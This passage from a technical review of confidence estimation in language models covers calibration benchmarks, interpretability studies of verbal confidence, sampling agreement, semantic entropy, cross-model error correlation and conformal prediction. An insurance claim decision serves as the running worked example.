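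The comparison within a dataset gives phrases an advantage, because Liu and colleagues derived each phrase's value from known outcomes but took the numbers as the models gave them. Recalibrating the numbers on the same outcomes might have lowered their error to that of the phrases. For GPT-4o, the numbers had a lower error than the phrases even without recalibration. An insurer with audited files can attach a measured accuracy to either format, if later claims resemble the audited ones.

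### ConfidenceBench

For a direct comparison of commercial models, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that they would not end up in training data. There are fifty questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after somebody puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
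- calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- recall of a particular word in a well-known text
- questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. Each time, the model gave the letter of its answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options. If a model refused or gave an unreadable response, the team entered a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made models that refuse the hard questions look better.

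The main measure is the Brier score. Somebody who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect

$$0.25 \times (1-0.25)^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875,$$

which serves as the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the baseline. A single human volunteer scored 0.105.

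For comparison, the last column of the table gives $a(1-a)$, the Brier score the same answers would get if the stated percentage for each were the overall accuracy $a$.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with a constant figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
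| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The top three have almost the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but its confidence figures improved on a constant figure by only 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.103 for the volunteer. The volunteer knew less than either model but was better at telling which answers to trust.

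The random baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because a guesser who is usually wrong and reports low confidence gets a good Brier score. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% does worse, scoring 0.220. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that did worse than the random baseline, but its stated percentages were still more useful than a constant would have been. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's percentages were much worse than a constant. Most were close to 25% or above 80%, and the answers with high percentages were often wrong.

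More computation generally helped. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was slightly worse with high effort, at 0.121. Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models did not always do well, since Flash-Lite did poorly despite being among Google's newest models in the test.

The test has only 200 questions, all in English and multiple-choice, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The reported variation between runs, 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from repeating the same questions, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change with different ones. Outsiders cannot inspect the questions. The volunteer worked through them once, with internet access and one minute for each, so 0.105 is one person's result and not a human average. On the supposedly unknowable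 questions, some models stated 25% but were right considerably more often, so the options may have been easier to guess than intended. None of the four kinds of question resembles reading a policy and deciding whether an exclusion applies.

The newest models in the test came from the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 families, while OpenAI's were all versions of the older GPT-5. Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88 for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, but on public question sets. ffrench-Constant and colleagues plan a public leaderboard for new releases. An insurer whose system runs on GPT-6 Astra cannot use GPT-5's score as a measure of that system's calibration.

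### When the model computes its confidence

These tests compare the stated figure with outcomes, but not with anything inside the model. A model might work out the number only when the prompt asks for it, or it might already have evaluated its answer by then. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

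The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier short answer, and then a request to rate that answer, ending in "Confidence:". A language model processes text in one direction, so its activations at the line break right after the answer cannot depend on the request that follows. If those activations already determine the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer without being asked. The team compared this line break with the final colon, just before the model writes its rating.

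*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations. The team took the average difference in activations between cases of high and low stated confidence and added it at the line break, which raised the rating. Subtracting it lowered the rating. Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order is consistent with the model storing an evaluation after the answer and retrieving it later. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

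*Patching* tests whether the stored information is enough to produce the rating. The team replaced the answer with meaningless average values, and high ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations in a single layer, at the line break alone, brought back part of the confidence.

The swap experiment tests whether the line break stores an evaluation of the answer or just the answer itself. The team took activations at the line break from a low-confidence case and inserted them into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps in the other direction raised it, and swaps between cases of equal confidence caused much smaller changes.

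Finally, the team blocked the model's attention to particular earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With the original long prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no such effect, probably because the information could pass through the many tokens in between. The storage account is therefore well supported, but the line break is probably not the only route.

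The stored evaluation is not just a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But Gemma's stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers slightly less well than the average token log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Which of the two does better elsewhere depends partly on post-training and, as Kim and Kang found, on the prompt used when measuring the token probability.

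Most of the experiments used brief answers without written reasoning. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small 24B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

### Evaluation and readout

Kumaran and colleagues show that an internal evaluation produces the stated number, but Miao and Ungar's results give less reason to think that evaluation is accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activation directions for accuracy and for stated confidence are almost perpendicular. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and unrelated directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so these two are about as unrelated as two chosen at random.

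Perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Miao and Ungar checked for this by comparing groups of directions instead of single ones. The correlation between the most strongly related combinations was 0.40 in one layer and mostly between 0.23 and 0.36 in the others, so the two kinds of information overlap a little.

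The relationship also depends on the task. In a second analysis, Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction from the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and an accuracy direction from the same comparison of high-accuracy and low-accuracy cases. When the model only had to rate its chances, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it was asked to solve the problem as well, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning the confidence direction pointed away from the accuracy direction.

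Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination, but that name may be too strong. In their joint prompt, the rating comes before the solution, and they describe taking activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. So they measured the effect of having a problem to solve, not of having solved it. The finding is still a reason to test asking for confidence in a separate request, which is easy to add to a system that now requests everything at once.

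The two studies are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues had models rate an existing answer, while Miao and Ungar asked for a rating before the model answered and compared it with the model's success rate over 50 attempts. Miao and Ungar tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the geometry they plot is for the version of Qwen without post-training. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model appears in both studies, and nobody has shown that the perpendicular directions also exist in Gemma 3 27B. A model could well evaluate its answer automatically and base its rating on that evaluation, without using better evidence of correctness elsewhere in its activations.

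Miao and Ungar argue for this explanation and tried to repair the readout. They used a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each mathematics problem, then steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. The expected calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama. But they had fitted the probe to known outcomes, and ordinary recalibration of the stated figures might have produced much of the same improvement.

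Better discrimination would be more convincing evidence, because rescaling figures cannot improve their ranking. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) splits the Brier score into its parts and finds better discrimination in two families of reasoning models. The probe had almost no calibration penalty, as expected after fitting, but it also separated right from wrong solutions better than the stated scores did. Eternis-Forecaster 8B did not show this gap.

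Another possibility is that the internal evaluation is mostly about something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* takes this view.

### Why small models stay near the top of the scale

In some small models the stated figure hardly varies. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B. The model stated confidence at or near the maximum for 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than chance, while a probe on its activations reached 0.805. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of these models' stated figures were below 0.5, and the figures clustered at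 high values even when the answers were wrong.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence figures to specific parts of two 3-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. For wrong answers, the team made a second version of the conversation containing the correct answer instead and compared the model's activations in the two versions. They focused on cases where the correct answer sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers.

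A small group of components in the middle and late layers produced most of the preference for high over low numbers. When the team removed the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, that preference shrank by 74% to 79%. The components were largely the same across datasets. In control tests, they responded to whatever answer the model had given, mostly regardless of whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components may make the model default to high numbers. However, they identified the components from a selected set of errors, so other kinds of overconfidence may have other causes.

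Interfering with ten of the components improved calibration on complete datasets, including questions the models had answered correctly. On one set of trivia questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 when the components' output was replaced with an average. A gentler intervention gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161). The stronger intervention therefore seems to have removed useful differences in confidence between right and wrong answers along with the bias.

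Training can also break the habit, but not easily. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a percentage based on how many of ten sampled answers had been right. The first attempt used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the training examples had high percentages, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. A second, unplanned attempt, which Cacioli labels exploratory, added questions the model got wrong and raised the AUROC to 0.774. The retrained model gave almost only 5% and 95% as its percentages. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22% of the time. Overall accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points.

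## What does agreement among samples or models show?

Another way to get a confidence figure is to run the system several times and count how often it reaches the same conclusion. This requires only the text of the answers, so it works even when a provider withholds token probabilities, and it avoids the model's tendency to write 90 or 95. But ten runs cost about ten times as much as one.

### Three ways to ask again

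The insurer could repeat the decision on claim 4127 in three ways:

- Send the same prompt to the same model several times. The answers differ because the software draws tokens at random, so agreement shows how little the decision depends on chance.
- Reword the prompt or reorder the answer options. Agreement shows that the decision does not depend on details that should be irrelevant.
- Send the file to different models. Agreement shows that the decision does not depend on one developer's training.

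The runs have to be separate, because models that see each other's answers can converge on a wrong one. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) mentions this risk for systems where models debate.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced repeated sampling as a way to improve accuracy. The model writes several chains of reasoning, and the software returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Using the agreement rate, the share of chains that reach that answer, as a confidence figure requires separate evidence.

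### Ten fresh runs of claim 4127

Suppose the insurer runs the file ten more times with the same prompt and temperature, and eight runs say "not covered". The agreement rate is 0.8, but ten runs are a small sample of all the runs the system could produce. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives the range of plausible underlying rates:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

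With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 10$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%. It estimates how often the system would refuse the claim, not how often such refusals are right. If the insurer ran the file 100 times and got 80 refusals, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%, but the insurer would know no more about whether its auditors would agree.

The log also contains a token probability of 0.97 for "not covered". This is compatible with 8 refusals in 10 runs, because the 0.97 is conditional on one chain of reasoning, whereas each run generates new reasoning. The expected refusal rate would be 80% if about 82% of possible chains supported refusal and the model always gave a probability of 0.97 to the answer its chain supported. If instead every chain supported refusal and only the final letter varied, two or more acceptances in ten runs would occur only about 3% of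 the time. The disagreement therefore probably arose in the reasoning, and a reviewer could read the two dissenting chains to see which clause the model interpreted differently.

The agreement rate also depends on the temperature. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so ten runs may be nearly identical. Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature on one set of questions that require combining several facts, and the share of questions whose sampled answers all meant the same thing fell from 89% to 79%. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is reported with it.

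### Semantic entropy

With free-text answers, somebody has to decide which answers count as the same. *Semantic entropy* groups them by meaning, which solves the problem of one refusal appearing in several wordings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the procedure:

1. Sample $N$ answers, typically ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. Compare each answer with the groups formed so far. One answer *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If a language model judges that the new answer and one already in a group entail each other, the new answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
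3. Work out each group's share of the answers and take the entropy of the shares.

If group $k$ contains $n_k$ answers, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Ten answers with ten different meanings give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. For claim 4127, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so

$$H = -0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}.$$

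Nats are the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the same result is 0.72 bits, so a log entry has to include the unit. Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy, partly because they miss rare answers. Sakai and colleagues add a standard correction of $(G-1)/2N$, where $G$ is the number of groups, which would raise the figure for claim 4127 to 0.55 nats.

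When a decision has fixed options, the groups are the options, as Sakai and colleagues point out. The entropy then gives less information than the count, because two refusals in ten would produce the same 0.50 nats as eight. For claim 4127, "8 of 10 runs refused" is therefore the better entry. Semantic entropy is more useful for free text, such as the reasons for the refusal.

### Evidence from 2024

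The main evaluation of semantic entropy is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic). They sampled ten answers per question and measured how well the entropy separated wrong answers from right ones.

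Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. The AUROC was 0.698 for P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. A simplified version of semantic entropy that counts answers, as in the formula above, performed about as well as the full version, which also uses token probabilities.

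The method sometimes wrongly separated answers that agreed. Asked when a broadcaster had launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. An insurer could have the same problem if one run cites "the flood exclusion" and another cites its clause number.

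Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They warned that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

### The same wrong answer ten times

If a model gives the same answer in all ten runs, its agreement rate is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly half of such unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets.

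Among unanimous answers, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every answer has the same entropy. Ma and colleagues replaced it with a measure based on the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. The overall size of these scores, which the probabilities do not preserve, may indicate how familiar the material is to the model. The new measure had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 on unanimous answers from two open models. This modest improvement is available only to organisations that can read the raw scores.

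Pawar and colleagues tested standard semantic entropy on the more recent GPT-5.4 and found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven datasets. In 39% to 99% of the questions with fabricated answers, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into one group.

These results are much worse than the 0.790 from 2024, but the models, datasets and grouping method all differ. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were similar enough. Two amounts on a cheque that differ by one digit can have very similar embeddings. A variant that used the degree of similarity instead of forming groups raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.77 on cheques and from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries. So on those two datasets, the samples often differed in ways the grouping missed. On two other datasets, the variant stayed below 0.55.

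Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tried to make models give identical outputs less often. In a pilot test on reading-comprehension questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers. They then trained three small models on several wordings of each correct answer. The best result was for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, where the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to 0.839. Standard training on single answers raised it to 0.803, so most of the gain did not come from the varied wordings.

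Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. Sakai and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answer 12,032 exam questions 128 times each, and split each question's answers into sixteen groups of eight. A majority vote among the groups was right on 40.7% of the questions. A vote that gave weight to consistent groups and to similar reasoning was right on 42.2%. On 55% of the questions, none of the sixteen groups chose the right answer, so no method of choosing among the groups' answers could have found it.

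Consistent errors are a particular risk when information is missing from the file. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions that depend on a special definition the prompt leaves out. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement across ten samples had an AUROC of only 0.616 for detecting wrong answers, almost the same as stated confidence at 0.617. When the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, the AUROC for disagreement fell to 0.557. Insurance policies often redefine common words in this way. If a policy defines "storm" by wind speed and the definitions page is missing, the model may apply the everyday meaning in all ten runs.

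### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often answers with high agreement are wrong. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from a competition mathematics test and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

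Agreement correlated positively with correctness for every model and prompt type, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same science questions, but about equally accurate. Its majority answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for mini, yet it reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, compared with 62% for mini. Those high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 36% of the time for mini.

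Prompting mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Ding did not test OpenAI's models that reason by default, so current systems may do better. The insurer cannot apply the 48% to claim 4127 either. The claim also has an agreement rate of 80%, but reading a policy is a different task.

The participants wrote their own prompts, so Ding's data also shows what happens when the wording changes. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, with at least 80% agreement but at most 30% of its answers correct. Many consistent errors therefore persist when the prompt changes. However, on average only two or three people tried each question, the participants may have shared code, and some of the official answers appear to be wrong.

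Reordering the options had a larger effect. In a separate test on 48 science questions, Ding compared the original order of the four options with two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and mini's for 35%. Some of the agreement among runs with a fixed order therefore reflects an option's position rather than its content. An insurer whose system answers "A" for "covered" and "B" for "not covered" can check for this by swapping the letters in half of the runs.

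### Do different models make different mistakes?

An error that one model repeats may be noticed if another model, with different training, answers differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how often this happens, using public results from two leaderboards. It compares each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, since accurate models often agree just by being right.

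On the first leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33%. On the second, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Adding a leading model from a second company may therefore provide less independence than a buyer would expect.

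Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 67% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 71% for Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for Opus 4.7. The figures would have been 27% to 38% by chance. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong, and the result for Opus could be due to chance.

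The closest test to an insurer's work is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for pairs, and it is inflated if the team counted questions that only one model failed.

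A majority vote of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, whose average accuracy was about 75%. It lost to the best model partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. The models also answered from memory, whereas an insurer's system is given the policy.

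### Agreement between two models on a yes/no decision

If a claim is either covered or not covered, two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. The relevant figure is then how often they are wrong on the same claims. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that still works in this case. Among pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it is the share in which both are wrong in the same way.

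In an invented example, two models are each right on 75% of claims, and the table shows what happens as their errors overlap more.

| Claims on which both are wrong | Claims on which they agree | Accuracy when they agree | Accuracy of each when they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.25% (independent errors) | 62.5% | 90% | 50% |
| 15% | 80% | 81% | 50% |
| 25% (identical errors) | 100% | 75% | no such claims |

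In the middle row, the measure of shared errors is 0.15/0.35, or 43%, compared with 14% for independent errors. Agreement raises the chance that a decision is right from 75% to only 81%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%. Disagreement is the stronger signal here because it means one of the models is wrong, whereas both can be wrong when they agree.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in practice. The developers ran a second model to save money, and its disagreement with the first on one item exposed a wrong output that had already passed their checks.

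### Disagreement between models as a warning

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score for free-text answers from this idea. It has two parts:

- *self-disagreement*, which is 1 minus the average similarity among one model's own answers
- *extra disagreement between models*, which is how much less similar its answers are to other models' answers than to each other

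Their sum is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers. When a model repeats a wrong answer, its self-disagreement is zero, but the sum is high if the other models answer differently.

In a test of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, two answers from each model worked better on average than ten from one model. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that require combining facts. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

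The gains for commercial models were smaller. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose result is still close to chance. The score works best when a question has one correct answer that models phrase similarly, and poorly for summaries, where good answers differ. It also misses errors that the models share.

A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second model. This predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty on exam questions, trivia and school mathematics, and it takes only one pass through the second model. Since many providers withhold token probabilities, the second model would often have to be an open model.

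### What the insurer can log for claim 4127

The insurer can record that 8 of 10 fresh runs returned "not covered", that the 95% interval for the agreement rate is 49% to 94%, and which model version, prompt and temperature it used. It should not write "confidence: 0.80". The two runs with a different answer are a reason to have somebody check the file, especially since the single-run probability of 0.97 did not indicate any disagreement.

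The two acceptances are a stronger reason to doubt the decision than ten refusals out of ten would have been to trust it. With ten refusals, the interval for the rate of agreement would still have run from 72% to 100%, and a misreading common to every run would have produced the same count. To estimate from either count the chance that the decision is right, the insurer would have to rerun its audited claims in the same way and see how often the auditors upheld decisions with that level of agreement.

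## What does a conformal guarantee allow a record to say?

Token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement rates all need an audit before anyone knows how often decisions with a given figure are right. *Conformal prediction* starts with the audit, using past cases with known answers to decide which answers to keep for a new case. The answers it keeps form the conformal set, and the long-run rate at which such sets contain the right answer is their *coverage*. The method works with any model, although a poor model gives large sets. Its guarantee is mathematically proven but weaker than a reader may assume on seeing "90%" next to an answer.

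### Building a set from known cases

The usual version is *split conformal prediction*, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe as follows:

1. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is higher the worse answer $y$ fits case $x$.
2. Take $n$ other cases with known right answers, the *calibration cases*, and compute the score of the right answer in each.
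3. For a coverage target of $1-\alpha$, find the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores and call it $\hat q$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

"Split" means that the data used to choose the score in step 1 is separate from the calibration cases. The choice of score doesn't affect the guarantee, but it determines how large the sets are. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in applying the method.

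### Claim 4127 and 500 audited claims

Suppose the insurer draws 500 recent claims at random and has its auditors decide each one. (The 400 decisions in the earlier audit all had a stated confidence of 90%, while these 500 come from the whole range of claims.) The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the label, so a label with a probability of 0.97 scores 0.03. The insurer wants 90% coverage, and

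$$\lceil 501 \times 0.9 \rceil = \lceil 450.9 \rceil = 451,$$

so the threshold is the 451st smallest score, which is 0.98.

For claim 4127, the model gave "not covered" a probability of 0.97 and "covered" 0.03. Each label's score is one minus its probability, so "not covered" scores 0.03 and "covered" scores 0.97. Both scores are below the 0.98 threshold, so both labels stay in the set, and the method does not determine whether the claim is covered.

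If the 451st smallest score is 0.98, then the model gave the right label a probability of 0.02 or less on at least 50 of the 500 audited claims. When a model is that confidently wrong on a tenth of its claims, a label with a probability of 0.03 can't be ruled out, even though the model gave its answer a probability of 0.97. The set would have contained only "not covered" if the model had given that label a probability of more than 0.98.

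### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent draws from one unchanging stream of claims meet this requirement. If the insurer calibrates on claims it audited only because a customer appealed, those claims are not exchangeable with ordinary new ones.

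The 500 audited scores and the score of the new claim's right label make a list of 501. The new score is still unknown because the right label is unknown. But if the claims are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 501. The right label is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 451st smallest audited score, which means its rank in the full list is 451 or lower. This has probability 451/501, or about 0.9002. With the 450th smallest audited score as the threshold, the probability would be 450/501, just below 90%, so the formula has to use $n+1$ rather than $n$.

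In general,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new case, $Y_{n+1}$ its right answer and $C$ the set. Only the upper bound needs the scores to be free of ties.

The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, but it requires the insurer to fix the score in advance. If the insurer compares two models on the 500 audited claims, keeps the more accurate one, and then calibrates on the same claims, the guarantee no longer holds.

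The probability also averages over all the sets of 500 claims the insurer might have drawn. With one particular set, the coverage of future claims will be somewhat higher or lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent claims with no tied scores, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(451, 50), with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The insurer's long-run coverage therefore probably lies between about 87% and 92.5%. To be 95% sure of getting at least 90%, the insurer could use the 462nd smallest score as its threshold, which would make some prediction sets larger.

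### An average over claims

The 90% describes how often the procedure's sets contain the right answer over many claims, not the probability that any particular set does. For example, the set for claim 4127 contains both labels, so if one of them is right, the probability for that set is 100%, not 90%.

For a set with one label, 90% can be too high. Suppose 60% of the insurer's claims get both labels and 40% get just one. The two-label sets are never wrong, so all the errors that the target allows fall on the others. If coverage is 90% overall, the single-label sets are right only 75% of the time:

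$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.9$$

These are the sets that a reader is most likely to take as a confirmed decision. An insurer that wants to know how often these sets are right has to count them separately.

An incorrect log entry for claim 4127 would be:

> Conformal analysis confirms with 90% confidence that the policy does not cover the loss.

A correct one would be:

> At a 90% coverage target, the conformal set contains both "covered" and "not covered", so the method did not settle this claim. The target applies on average across claims like the 500 audited ones and is not a probability for this claim.

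The first entry would still be wrong if the set had contained only "not covered".

### Removing doubtful statements from free text

A refusal letter has no short list of alternatives to choose from. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method to free text by making the text less specific until it is probably right. They treat a text as the set of all more detailed statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the statement that he was born on a particular farm there. Removing details makes the set larger, and a text that makes no statements cannot be wrong.

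A language model splits the text into statements and scores each one. The score can be the model's stated confidence, or the number of times the statement appears in five more answers the model writes to the same question. For each calibration text, the software finds the lowest threshold above which every statement is right. It takes the corrected quantile of these thresholds, as in step 3, and removes any statement in a new text that scores below it. At a 90% target, at least 90% of the shortened texts should contain no errors, on average.

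Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4, scoring each statement by how often it was repeated. Before filtering, only about 25% of its short biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the statements. On questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the statements raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing about a tenth of the statements.

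They checked the statements by hand for only 50 inputs per dataset. When they repeatedly split these into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct texts matched the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 points, partly because each test used so few texts.

The losses can be much larger with weaker models. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, filtered texts by two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. At a target of just 80%, the filter removed roughly 80% to 90% of all statements on most topics, including more than 80% of the correct ones. On average, four or five statements per text remained.

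Reasoning is harder to filter because a step may make sense only if earlier steps remain. If the filter removes "the policy defines a storm by wind speed" from a refusal, the conclusion that the wind was too weak loses its basis. A method called Coherent Factuality keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step depends on. But *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that filtering with the method's hand-made scores removes up to 60% of the true statements at strict targets.

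Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a better score on features such as a step's position and its links to other steps. At a 97% target on mathematics problems, the filter kept an average of 1.76 statements per problem, up from 0.73, but the solutions averaged 7.3 statements, so it still removed about three quarters of them. Coverage fell short of the target by up to half a percentage point. At targets of 98% and 99%, the filter removed everything, because only 19% of the 202 solutions contained any errors and there was too little data to set such a strict threshold.

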